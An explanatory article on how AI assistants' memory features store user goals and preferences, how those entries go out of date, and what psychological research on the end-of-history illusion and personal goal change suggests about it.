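# Keeping an AI assistant's record of a user's goals up to date as the user changes

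## What assistants store about a user's goals, and how it goes out of date

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, which by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. The model's answer depends on its training and on the text it is given, called the context. To give the assistant a memory, the company keeps notes about each user outside the model and adds them to the context when that user starts a new conversation. Many of the notes record facts, such as a name or a home town. Others record stored goals. A stored goal is a note of what the user wants that the assistant keeps and applies in later conversations. It can be an aim, such as passing an exam in June or giving up takeaway, or a standing preference, such as getting shorter answers.

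A stale goal is a stored goal that the user had when the assistant saved it but no longer has. The user may have forgotten that the assistant saved it, or never have known. She may also have expected to change less than she did, a tendency psychologists call the end-of-history illusion. The assistant then keeps fitting its answers to the old goal.

### From custom instructions to profiles

OpenAI built ChatGPT's memory features in stages, beginning in July 2023 with a box in the settings where users could write what the model should know about them and how it should respond. In *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI said that ChatGPT would consider this text in every conversation from then on. Its examples included a teacher who no longer has to repeat that she teaches third-grade science and a shopper with a family of six. Both entries will eventually need editing, because teachers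 change classes and children leave home, but the users wrote the entries themselves and know where to find them.

OpenAI next added saved memories, beginning with a small test on 13 February 2024. ChatGPT could store single details during a chat, either at the user's request or without being asked, according to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). OpenAI later gave April 2024 as the launch date. VentureBeat reported that the wider release covered all subscribers to the paid Plus plan outside Europe and South Korea, and free users followed in September.

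ChatGPT saves nearly all of its memories without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from the chat histories of 80 volunteers and searched the messages behind them for words such as "remember" or "store". They found an explicit request in 84 cases, about 4%. A word search will miss some requests in unusual wording, but probably too few to change the conclusion. A user tidying up her stored goals would therefore mostly be dealing with entries she never asked the assistant to keep.

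On 10 April 2025 OpenAI added a third form, which it calls chat history. ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations and keeping a written profile based on them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was excited about "ai systems that get to know you over your life", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can now remember all your past conversations*. The programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print its profile of him and published long extracts in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025). One line describes him in the present tense as a keen birdwatcher with a fondness for pelicans, based on conversations it dates to between June and October 2024. He printed the profile in May 2025, seven months after the last of those conversations. He may still have these interests, but ChatGPT added the present tense, and the line would read the same if he had lost them since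 October.

In a 2026 post, OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company acknowledged that saved memories, the older feature, "tend to go stale over time and eventually become incorrect or irrelevant". It gave no figure for how many or how fast, and it had some reason to criticize the old design because it was introducing a replacement, a background process called "dreaming" that rewrites the memory from past chats. The old design remains in use. Users who have the option can switch back to the list of individual entries, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current help page. ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, whereas details from past chats can change, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*

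Claude, Anthropic's assistant, also changed how it stores memory, but in a different direction. Its older memory was a single summary that the system rewrote every 24 hours. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this for most users with short topic files that Claude updates during the chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved to September and finds the next conversation already up to date. This case is easy because the user states the change explicitly. A change to deletion matters more for old goals. If a user deletes a conversation, the entry drawn from it now stays, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and the entry is hard to check without the conversation. Under the older system, deleting a conversation also removed what the summary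 had drawn from it.

### How an old line reaches a new conversation

ChatGPT's model starts each conversation with a system prompt, a block of text that the company writes and the user normally doesn't see. One day after ChatGPT's memory feature launched, Willison (2024) got the model to print this prompt and found that it included a tool called "bio". The model sends a sentence to the tool, and the sentence then appears in the system prompt of later conversations.

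A year later the security researcher Johann Rehberger printed the same block again. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* describes a numbered list of saved memories, each with a date and a plain sentence such as "The user lives in Seattle." The profile sections followed the list. Many of their entries had a confidence tag, and every tag he saw was "high". He warned that some details could be inexact because the model had produced the printout and sometimes makes up entries.

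*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models misuse memories, represents the memory of user *u* as a set of statements, M<sub>u</sub> = {m<sub>1</sub>, …, m<sub>n</sub>}. The model receives the prompt p = [M<sub>u</sub> ‖ q], which is the text of the memories followed by the new question, q. In the simplest setting, which according to the paper many deployed systems use, the prompt includes the whole set every time. This notation gives the statements no order or date, so it doesn't show that a goal from January is older than one from November. ChatGPT's list does include dates, and a capable model can draw conclusions from them, but Rehberger's extract contains no rule for using them.

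OpenAI's general rules for conflicting instructions don't settle which saved memory is current. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives each instruction the authority of the message that contains it. A system message outranks a developer's message, which outranks a user's. Between messages of the same rank, a later one supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts or makes irrelevant. This works well inside a conversation. If a user says "make it vegetarian" and ten minutes later "actually, add bacon", the model should follow the second instruction. But saved memories all arrive in one block at the start, so an eleven-month-old memory has the same standing as yesterday's. When the model can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants it to consider common-sense cues such as the time between messages, but to lean towards treating the earlier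 context as still relevant.

Models may not reliably discount old entries, such as a line from January read in December. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which newer information undercuts a stored memory, found that a model can recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the update. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a related fault, in which a memory from one part of life affects the answer to a question about another, and found a median failure rate of 53% across 18 models. They had searched for cases that cause models to fail, so the rate should be lower in ordinary use. In Willison's own example, which was mild, he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and got one with a large sign naming his home town.

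OpenAI foresaw that a user's profile could intrude on unrelated requests. In the text surrounding custom instructions in 2023, it told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and to first consider how closely the request was related. A user known as swyx extracted this text, and Willison (2023) quoted it on the day of release. The extracted text doesn't mention the profile's age, so it does little to help with stale goals, which are often still relevant to the request. An old training plan, for example, bears directly on a question about exercise, so the model may use it and give advice for a goal the user has dropped.

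### Goals, preferences and the evidence

A goal in the narrow sense ends when the user reaches it, misses it or gives it up. A preference, such as being vegetarian, describes how the user likes things to be, and no event completes it. The term "stored goal" covers both because an assistant keeps and applies them in the same way, but they should go out of date differently, and most of the evidence is about preferences.

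In the study of donated ChatGPT histories, goals are hard to count separately from preferences. Dash and colleagues found something about the user's mental life in 52% of entries. Of these, 73% contained a "desire", a category that combines preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals, and 16% contained an "intention", meaning a commitment to do something. Desires therefore appear in about 38% of all entries and intentions in about 8%. It is not known how many of the desires had an end point. Dash and colleagues also class desires and intentions as durable compared with emotions. This is plausible, but they take it from personality psychology and did not measure how long any entry stayed true.

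Tests of memory systems also tend to focus on preferences and facts. Pulipaka and colleagues say that memories in deployed assistants typically consist of these, and their test uses the same kinds of memories. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) argues more broadly that earlier benchmarks mostly check whether a system can retrieve what a user once said, and do very little to test how it handles information that the user later updates or withdraws. Results about preferences probably carry over to goals in some respects, such as how a model treats two conflicting entries. They can't show how a system handles a goal that the user has achieved, because a preference isn't something a user achieves.

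### Five ways for a goal to go stale

A stored goal may be out of date because the user has achieved it. For example, an assistant might still offer practice questions to a user who has passed her driving test. Assistants can easily miss a user's success because people tend to stop asking for help with a goal once they've achieved it.

A stored goal may refer to a date that has passed. OpenAI gives the example of a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is out of date by Sunday. The assistant can't tell from the date alone whether the user held the party or postponed it.

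A stored goal may be out of date because circumstances have made it impossible, as when a language school closes or an employer moves a job abroad. The user may still want to achieve the goal as much as ever. A life event such as a new job, a birth or an injury can make several goals impossible at once, and the user will often mention the event without listing those goals.

A stored goal can go out of date because the user no longer wants it. This is probably the hardest case to detect, because it can happen without a deadline passing or any particular event. A user who no longer mentions learning Italian may have given up, or may be getting on fine with a teacher and a textbook.

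Finally, a more specific goal may have replaced the stored one. For example, "get fit" may have become "swim two kilometres twice a week". The old line is still roughly true but too vague, and if both stay in the list, the model can satisfy the old one with a cycling plan that is no use for the new one.

How an assistant should treat an outdated goal depends on why it went out of date. An achieved goal is still worth knowing about as history, and the user may take up an impossible one again when circumstances improve.

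Some entries are wrong when the assistant saves them, rather than becoming outdated later. In the ChatGPT study, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and the assistant saved that the user likes Nirvana, which the request doesn't establish. Another user wanted cheap meals for more energy through the day, and the assistant turned this small request into a standing goal of improving his energy levels by adjusting his diet. Dash and colleagues had a model rate every entry against the user's history, and it rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The true share of errors may be lower, since the model had no access to files that users had uploaded. Comparing an entry with the original conversation can show that it was wrong when saved, but not that it has since become outdated. The study's finding that 84% of entries are directly grounded in what users wrote is therefore no evidence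 that those entries are still true.

### One user, four entries

In January 2026 a user's assistant saves four things about her:

- (A) She is training for a marathon on 18 October 2026.
- (B) She is saving for a house deposit by eating out less.
- (C) She eats no meat.
- (D) She wants blunt criticism of her novel drafts.

In August she mentions that she has torn a knee ligament. She doesn't mention the race, and the four entries stay unchanged. In December 2026 she opens a new conversation, and all four go into the context again.

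Suppose she asks for a way to stay active over the holidays, some four months after the injury. Working from (A), the assistant writes her a week of running with a long run on Sunday. The entry is out of date both because the ligament injury in August almost certainly ruled out the race and because the race date passed in October. A check of the date alone would have caught this on 19 October, but not in the weeks between the injury and the race, when the entry was already out of date.

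Entry (B) records both an aim and a method, and either can go out of date while the other still holds. The user may have bought the house, given up on buying it, or switched to saving through a fixed monthly transfer. When she asks for a good restaurant for her father's seventieth birthday, the assistant, still relying on entry (B), suggests that she cook at home and put the money towards the deposit.

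Nothing in the August conversation mentions (C), and it may well still be true. If she began eating chicken during her recovery, the assistant will answer a request for quick high-protein dinners with lentil and tofu recipes, and she can correct it in one sentence. It would arguably be worse for the assistant to drop the entry because it is eleven months old and suggest chicken when she still doesn't eat it.

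As for (D), suppose she finished the novel in November. One evening in December, the day before it goes to an agent, she pastes in the first chapter and asks for a last look. She wants to know about typos, but the assistant replies that the opening is flat and that the sister character should be cut. She asked for that kind of answer in January, when she still had months to rewrite.

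## Whether people foresee changes in their own goals

An assistant that saves a goal could ask the user how long she expects to have it. Her answer is useful only if people can foresee changes in what they want. Psychologists have studied this much more for personality, values and tastes than for goals. Their best-known finding is that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change, though some of the evidence for this finding is weaker than it first appears.

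### The 2013 studies

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, nearly all recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the three largest studies, they randomly assigned people to be "predictors" or "reporters". Both groups described themselves as they were at the time. Predictors also described how they expected to be in ten years, and reporters how they had been ten years earlier. The researchers then compared predictors of each age with reporters ten years older. For example, they compared the changes 30-year-olds expected over the next decade with the changes 40-year-olds remembered from the last one.

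For personality, participants filled in a ten-item questionnaire on five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. For values, they rated the importance of ten principles, such as success and security. Both measured change as the size of the difference between the two ratings, regardless of direction. For preferences, participants named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, then said which of the five had been or would be different.

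| What people rated | Participants | Gap | How the gap varied with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | −0.14 | No clear variation |
| Values | 2,717 | −0.46 | Smaller in older people (−0.34 from age 50) |
| Preferences | 7,130 | −0.19 | Smaller in older people (−0.08 from age 50) |

The gap is a regression coefficient, and a negative value means predictors expected less change than the older reporters remembered. Older people expected and remembered less change than younger people, but even the oldest group expected too little change if the reporters' memories were right.

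To look for a practical effect, Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 170 adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, about concert tickets. Some named their current favourite band and the most they would pay today to see it in ten years. Others named their favourite band of ten years ago and the most they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group would pay $129 on average, 61% more than the second group's $80, and the gap was about the same at every age.

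The psychologist and writer Christian Jarrett doubted that this comparison was fair. In *“The end of history illusion” illusion* (2013), he pointed out that people looking back know things about the band that people looking ahead can't. Those looking back may have disliked its later albums or already seen it several times, so the $49 difference can't be attributed to changed taste alone. This matters less for a stored goal, because new information can make a goal lose its value just as a change of taste can.

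### Memory and cautious answers

The reporters' half of the comparison depends on memory. A 40-year-old who exaggerates how different she was at 30 produces the same gap as a 30-year-old who expects too little change. To check this, Quoidbach and colleagues used MIDUS, a long-running survey of American adults, in which 3,808 people had filled in a personality questionnaire in 1995–96 and again in 2004–06. MIDUS used a different questionnaire, so they couldn't compare the scores directly. They calculated how closely each pair of ratings agreed, where a higher figure means less change. Agreement was 0.52 between the two MIDUS measurements, 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. The reporters thus remembered about as much change as the MIDUS participants had gone through, and the predictors expected less.

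This check covers only personality, and the 2013 paper has no similar check for values. For preferences, Quoidbach and colleagues argue that people can reliably remember simple facts such as who their best friend was. Jarrett noted that they cite no data for this, and the paper's supplement gives some reason to doubt it. The survey had also asked about favourite films, but more than 200 people left the question blank, and the researchers dropped it because people apparently find it hard to remember their favourite film from ten years ago.

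Another objection would stand even if everyone's memory were perfect. Predictors may know that they will change but not in which direction, and then their most sensible answer looks like a prediction of no change. Let *c* be a person's score today and *P* her score in ten years, which she doesn't know. Her best single guess is the average of the possibilities, E(P), and the researchers record her predicted change as |E(P) − c|. Each reporter has already lived through one of the possibilities, so the average change among reporters is E|P − c|. For any set of possibilities,

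|E(P) − c| ≤ E|P − c|.

Suppose a woman rates her extraversion at 4 out of 7 and correctly believes that in ten years it is equally likely to be 3 or 5. Her best guess is 4, so her predicted change is zero, even though she expects to move a point in one direction or the other. A thousand people like her would show a large end-of-history gap between predicted and actual change, although none of them was mistaken.

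Quoidbach and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem and ran a follow-up with 1,163 people. They asked how much participants had changed "as a person" over the last ten years, or would change over the next ten, which people can answer without predicting the direction of change. The gap appeared again. Jarrett thought this only partly solved the problem, and he seems right, because someone may answer the general question by picturing one likely future self and judging how different it is. Their answer would again leave out their uncertainty about direction.

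The preference study has a similar problem. Someone who sees a 40% chance of change in each of five favourites should expect two of them to change, but if she has to answer "same" or "different" for each one, she will say "same" five times. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", but the main analysis reduced their answers to two categories. On the full scale the gap was still statistically significant, but the coefficient was −0.06 instead of −0.19. So the two-way split probably produced a good part of the reported gap in preferences.

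### Following the same people

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) compared each person's forecast with what later happened to that person, which none of the 2013 studies did. It covered two groups of young Americans. The first, 155 college students, answered surveys in December 2013 and a year later. The second, 203 graduating students, answered surveys in May 2016 and that September. In the first survey, participants rated their personality and values and predicted their later ratings. In the second, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their earlier answers. The graduating students also took a short quiz each time and predicted how well they would do in the next one.

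On average, people predicted much less change than their later ratings showed, by 0.72 standard deviations. They also underestimated how much they had changed in the past, by 0.51 standard deviations. This is evidence against the idea that exaggerated memories create the whole effect, but it also contradicts the 2013 conclusion that people remember past change fairly accurately. The difference between predicted and remembered change, which the 2013 studies measured, was only 0.18 standard deviations.

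These figures probably overstate how wrong the students were. A forecast is still a single guess, so the problem of unknown direction applies here too. The ratings are also noisy. Someone who hasn't changed will often give a slightly different answer a year later, and the difference counts as actual change. A prediction made a few minutes after the first rating contains much less of this noise. Over two weeks, when personality can hardly have changed, the correlation between repeated ratings was 0.80 for the five-item personality measure and 0.92 for a ten-item one. The ten-item measure was the only one of the six that did not show the general pattern. This could be chance, but we would expect the less noisy measure to be an exception if noise accounts for part of the result.

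In *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) followed 2,390 MIDUS participants through three surveys about nine years apart. At the middle survey, participants rated their current lives, their lives ten years earlier and their expected lives ten years later on a scale from 0 to 10. Average satisfaction barely changed across the three surveys (7.91, 7.98 and 7.94), while the average forecast was 8.20. Younger and middle-aged people expected too much improvement, and older people expected too much decline. In *Realism and Illusion in Americans’ Temporal Views of Their Life Satisfaction*, Lachman, Röcke and colleagues (2008) had reported a similar pattern over eight to ten years. Harris and Busseri concluded that, contrary to the end of history illusion, most people were either accurate or expected too much change.

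Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that this mixes up averages and individuals. The average can stay nearly the same while individuals change, because one person's gain cancels another's loss. They reanalysed the MIDUS data person by person and found that people had underestimated their own change, most clearly from their early forties to their early seventies. People over 75 seemed to overestimate it, but there were few of them in the data.

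The reply is right about averages, but Harris and Busseri had also counted individuals. They found that 37.7% of people predicted the amount of change correctly, 35.9% expected too little and 26.4% expected too much. "Accurate or too much" describes most people, but nearly three in five of those who got it wrong expected too little change, as in the illusion. People therefore leaned towards underestimating change but were not generally blind to it. The coefficient in the 2020 reanalysis was small too, at 0.15, if it stands for points on the scale from 0 to 10. Noise could account for some of that, because people rated their lives only once on each occasion.

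### Students in Britain and Macau

The effect may also depend on culture. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, gave the ten-item personality questionnaire to 76 British students and 99 Chinese students in Macau. Unlike the 2013 studies, their study compared people of the same age. The British students remembered an average change of 1.75 points per item over the past ten years and expected 1.05 over the next ten. The Chinese students remembered 1.20 and expected 1.17, no real difference. The pattern was the same for values.

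The two groups expected nearly the same amount of future change and differed mainly in how much past change they remembered. Guo and Spina explain this by how distant the past feels. The British students felt further from their past selves, and people who felt further away reported more change. If Guo and Spina are right, the gap between remembered and expected change among Westerners may come at least partly from overestimating past change. Molouki and colleagues found that their American students made the opposite error and remembered too little change, so overestimation can't fully explain the gap. Guo and Spina also never measured actual change, so their results don't show whether the Chinese students were better forecasters or simply remembered less change.

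### Projection bias

Economists have described a related error more exactly. Loewenstein, O’Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Their model makes the predicted taste a weighted mix of the true future taste and the present one:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

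Here u(c, s) is how much a person values something, *c*, when she is in state *s*. A state can be anything that affects her tastes, such as hunger or habit. She is now in state *s′* and is trying to imagine her tastes in state *s*. The weight α ranges from 0, where she predicts her future tastes correctly, to 1, where she expects them to be the same as they are now.

They illustrate this with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack for a set time the following week. Of those who were hungry when choosing and would be hungry when the snack came, 78% chose an unhealthy one. Of those who had just eaten when choosing and would have just eaten when the snack came, 26% did. Of those who had just eaten when choosing but would be hungry when the snack came, 56% did, so this group allowed for the coming hunger but not enough. A rough application of the formula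 to these percentages gives α = (78 − 56) / (78 − 26), or about 0.4.

The same weight can show what might happen to entry (D), the novelist's wish for blunt criticism. Suppose blunt criticism is worth 8 out of 10 to her in January, when she has months left to rewrite. On the evening before the book goes to an agent, it will be worth 2, and a check for typos will be worth 4. In January, the assistant asks which she will want that evening. With α at 0.4, she predicts that blunt criticism will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. She correctly foresees that she will want it less, but 4.4 is still more than 4, so she tells the assistant to keep the criticism blunt to the end.

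Projection bias can also make people give up a goal too readily. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year ahead. Those who didn't receive a transplant later reported feeling better than they had expected, probably because they had underestimated how well they would adapt. Similarly, a runner who has just torn a ligament may sincerely say that she is finished with running. If an assistant then deleted every trace of entry (A), it would be relying on a prediction she made in an unusually bad week.

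### How much people change, and in which direction

It is often easier to predict that people will change than how. Between the first and last MIDUS surveys that Harris and Busseri used, about 18 years apart, life satisfaction rose for 35.6% of people, stayed the same for 34.5% and fell for 29.9%. Someone who knew these figures could predict that a given person's rating would change and be right 65.5% of the time, but would have little idea whether it would rise or fall.

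In the one-year study by Molouki and colleagues, about half the students also went down on the personality measure, and the rest went up. The average drop was 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average rise was 13. The students who went down had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points. People seem to leave out the possibility of getting worse, and this accounts for much of the error in the size of their forecasts.

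The direction of change is sometimes predictable, and then a forecast of no change can be correct. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 said they had become more open and extraverted over the previous ten years but expected neither trait to change further. The forecast for openness matches what researchers have measured, since openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age.

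The rate at which goals change can help an assistant decide how much to trust a stored goal, but the assistant needs to know the direction of change to replace it. If many savings goals end within a year, the assistant has reason to trust entry (B) less in December than in January. It has no reason to conclude that the user now wants to eat out more, because it can't tell from the rate what replaced the old goal. The direction is easier to guess for (D), since people should want less structural criticism as they run out of time to act on it. In most cases, though, only the user can supply the new goal.

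### From traits over ten years to goals over months

Most of this research concerns periods of ten years, while an assistant's entries are usually months old. Two studies cover shorter periods. Molouki and colleagues found that participants underestimated change over one year and also over four months, although the four months included leaving college, a bigger change than most users will go through between two conversations. Guo and Spina asked their general question about personal change again over one year and found the gap among 47 British students but not among 66 Chinese students, though the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant. Both papers studied students, whose lives may be less settled than those of older users. A 13-week study of preferences that also collected participants' forecasts comes closer to an assistant's situation.

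Young Western adults, at least, therefore probably expect too little change over months as well. But a ten-year change can't be divided by 120 to get a monthly rate, because change may come in bursts after a life event, and because noise makes up a larger share of any change measured over a short period.

Generalizing from personality to goals is harder to justify than generalizing from years to months. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime and compared the answers with surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. The participants thought personality traits changed less than nearly everything else on the list, but the traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, income or self-esteem, and often more. The misconception seemed to be limited to personality.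 The questions were about people in general, not the participants' own futures, so the study doesn't directly test the end-of-history illusion. But it suggests that people may be better at foreseeing change in other parts of their lives, possibly including their goals. The closest evidence on wants is the 2013 preference study, where the gap shrank once the answers allowed for uncertainty.

### Asking how long, or asking whether

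If an assistant asks a user how long she will keep avoiding restaurants to save for a house, she has to predict her own wishes, and she will probably name too long a period. None of these studies asked people for a duration, so a designer can't tell how much to correct her answer. The error may also be smaller, or absent, for some users. An answer like "for good" is better read as a sign of how strongly she wants the goal now than as a guide to how long she will keep it.

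If asked in December whether she is still saving, she can answer without having to imagine a future self, though she may still answer carelessly, which is a problem for the design of reconfirmation. Data on life satisfaction suggest that reports of the present can predict the future better than people's own forecasts do. In the results that Harris and Busseri report, people's forecasts correlated at 0.36 with how satisfied they were about nine years later, while their ratings of their lives at the time of the forecast correlated at 0.52. Even ratings from nine years before the forecast did better than the forecasts, at 0.45. Life satisfaction is not a goal, and it is stable on average, which favours present ratings, but people are probably not much better at forecasting how long they will want to cook at home.

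A user's general beliefs about change are also no substitute for asking. Hudson and colleagues (2020) followed 1,339 young adults for about four months and found that their personalities changed, but that believing personality can change was almost unrelated to whether it did. So if a user says she never changes her mind, the assistant has little reason to keep her goals for longer.

Daniel Gilbert, one of the psychologists behind the 2013 studies, concluded from them that someone who buys a ticket today for a concert in ten years should buy a refundable one, as he told Live Science in *You May Not Recognize Yourself in 10 Years*. An assistant can apply the same lesson by saving a goal without relying on the user's estimate of how long it will last, and by making it easy for her to drop.

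## How often personal goals change, and what changes them

Users are unreliable judges of how long they will want something, so an assistant may do better to rely on how long similar goals usually last. To measure this, some researchers ask people how important broad aims such as achievement or intimacy are to them. Others ask people to name a specific goal and check later whether they still name it. Broad aims are fairly stable, while specific goals change quickly.

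### Work goals over two years

Hyvönen, Feldt and colleagues (2011) surveyed 423 Finnish managers in spring 2006 and again in 2008 for *Changes in personal work goals in relation to the psychosocial work environment*. The managers were 24 to 35 at the start, and 84% were men. Both times, they wrote down their most important personal work or career goal. Coders sorted the answers into seven kinds of goal, plus a group for people who named no work goal. After two years, 285 managers (67%) had moved to a different group.

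| Goal in 2006 | Managers | Named the same kind in 2008 | Share of all managers naming it in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (training, professional development) | 134 | 45.5% | 28.4% |
| Progression (promotion) | 94 | 38.3% | 21.3% |
| Organization (success of the team or company) | 24 | 29.2% | 10.2% |
| Finance (pay) | 13 | 23.1% | 4.3% |
| Job change | 57 | 22.8% | 13.2% |
| Well-being | 56 | 19.6% | 13.7% |
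| Job security | 21 | 19.0% | 5.4% |

Competence goals look the most stable partly because they were popular. More than a quarter of all the managers named one in 2008, so many people would have matched their earlier answer by chance. If the 2006 answers had no bearing on the later ones, about 18% of managers would still have ended up in the same group, and 33% actually did. A two-year-old work goal was therefore only a weak guide to the current one.

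The 67% could overstate or understate how many goals went stale. The survey asked only for the most important goal, so a manager who still wanted a promotion but now cared more about his health counts as having changed, even though an assistant should keep his promotion goal. But a manager who had won one promotion and now wanted the next counts as unchanged, and 35% of the managers had won a promotion between the surveys. People with several goals may also have written down a different one only because it came to mind that day. A repeat survey after a week or two would have shown how common this was, but there wasn't one.

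As with life satisfaction, individuals' goals changed much more than the totals did. The total for each kind of goal hardly changed, apart from organizational goals, which rose from 24 managers to 43. Progression, for example, went from 22% to 21%. But of the 94 managers who wanted to progress in 2006, only 36 gave the same kind of answer two years later. Eighteen now wanted a different job, 14 wanted to build their competence, and 11 named an organizational goal.

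Hyvönen and colleagues also compared changes in managers' goals with changes in how well their work rewarded them, in respect, job security and career opportunities, measured on a scale from 1 to 5. Among managers who took up the goal of changing jobs, the average score had fallen from 4.04 to 3.78. Among those who dropped that goal, it had risen from 3.68 to 4.15. Some of these had presumably found the job they wanted, but that probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the analysis adjusts for job changes. The links were modest, with the kind of goal people took up or dropped accounting for 7 to 8% of the variation in how their rewards changed. The study also can't show whether the rewards or the goals changed first.

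The psychologist Brandtstädter's distinction between assimilation and accommodation can help interpret these changes. A person whose situation falls short of what she wants can try to change the situation (assimilation) or adapt the goal to it (accommodation). An obstacle can lead to either. After the same knee injury, one runner might book physiotherapy and enter a race in the spring, while another takes up swimming. An assistant that hears about an obstacle therefore has a reason to doubt that the user still has the goal, but it can't yet tell whether the user has given it up.

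### Broad aims in education, work and parenthood

Over longer periods, people's goals tend to follow the stages of life. Salmela-Aro, Aunola and Nurmi (2007), in *Personal Goals During Emerging Adulthood*, followed 297 Finnish university students for ten years. On average, the students had fewer goals about education, friendship and travel as time passed, and more about work, family and health. Ranta (2015), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Jyväskylä, found that education goals ranked first at age 20 and work goals at 23. These changes are partly predictable, so if a user says she graduates in June, an assistant can expect most of her coursework goals to end around then.

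Most life goals became less important to people between adolescence and young adulthood, but goals related to family and community did not, according to the abstract quoted in Neuroscience News' *From Teen Dreams to Adult Achievements*.

The birth of a first child should be a severe test of how stable goals are, since it takes so much of the parents' time and money. *Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood*, by Caroline Wehner and her team, compared 248 first-time parents with 294 people who were in a relationship and had no children. Participants rated six broad aims twice: achievement, power, variation, affiliation, altruism and intimacy. People who cared more than others about achievement in the first survey generally still did in the second, and each person's own ranking of the six aims stayed much the same. The average ratings also showed little sign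 of change.

PsyPost's report on the same study, *Mothers are less likely to endorse status-related life goals*, leads with a difference between mothers and women without children. The women who became mothers may already have cared less about status before the birth, so this difference is compatible with the finding of stability.

Two surveys can also miss goals that begin and end between them, such as getting a room ready for a baby. Surveying people more often is more likely to catch these goals. For example, Salmela-Aro surveyed 348 women and 277 of their partners early in pregnancy, a month before the birth and three months after it (*Women's and men's personal goals during the transition to parenthood*, 2000).

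Two-thirds of the Finnish managers changed their main work goal in two years, while new parents' life goals barely changed. The people and the periods differ, but the main reason is probably that the managers' goals were more specific. A new mother can care about achievement as much as ever and still drop her evening course, her plan to run a marathon and her hopes of a promotion this year. Most of the goals that an assistant stores are closer to the evening course than to achievement in general. An entry such as "family comes first" might stay accurate for many years, but that doesn't mean the entry about the course is still accurate.

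Broad aims shift over a lifetime. *Cooperation and conflict in romantic partners' personal projects* summarizes a theory from the psychologist Baltes and others in which young adults aim mainly to grow, middle-aged people to keep what they have, and old people to prevent losses or make up for them. A user might want to get fitter at 30 and to stay fit at 55. This shift is too slow to matter much for an entry saved last year, but it could matter if someone uses an assistant for decades.

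### Preferences over thirteen weeks

None of this research measures change over a few weeks. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) measured this for preferences in *HorizonBench*, because they wanted realistic rates of change for a test of whether AI models notice when a user's preferences have changed. The models often don't notice.

In one study, 160 people completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart, over 13 weeks. In each survey they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some of these were concrete, such as how much they liked spicy food or crowded places, and others concerned values, such as planning and taking risks. Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those too. Two weeks later, they said whether the event had happened and rated the same six again. The dataset contains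 83,024 ratings.

Li and colleagues had all six before-and-after ratings for 470 events that had happened or were underway. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5% of the events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average, more than half the length of the scale. This percentage of events depends heavily on the size of the move required.

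| Smallest move that counts | Share of events | Average number of ratings that moved | Average size of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 |

These ratings are noisy, like those in the personality studies, and even three-point moves can happen by chance. Suppose nobody's preferences change at all, but each rating has a probability *p* of moving by three points or more through noise alone. If the six ratings move independently, the probability that at least two of them move is

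1 − (1 − p)<sup>6</sup> − 6p(1 − p)<sup>5</sup>

If *p* is 5%, this gives about 3% of events, so most of the 17.5% would be real. If *p* is 13%, it gives about 18%, so noise could explain the whole result. But noise would then have moved about 2.2 ratings in the average event that counted, and the actual average was 2.6, so ratings moved together more than independent noise would make them. One event may really have changed several preferences, or some participants may have filled in a whole survey carelessly.

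One way to estimate how much of the change is noise is to look at people whose planned events never took place, since they also rated their six preferences again. If their ratings changed nearly as often as other people's, the events had little to do with the changes. Li and colleagues left cancelled and postponed events out of the main estimate and don't report a rate for them. Until someone calculates that rate from the published data, 17.5% is better read as how often ratings change after an event than as how often events change what people want.

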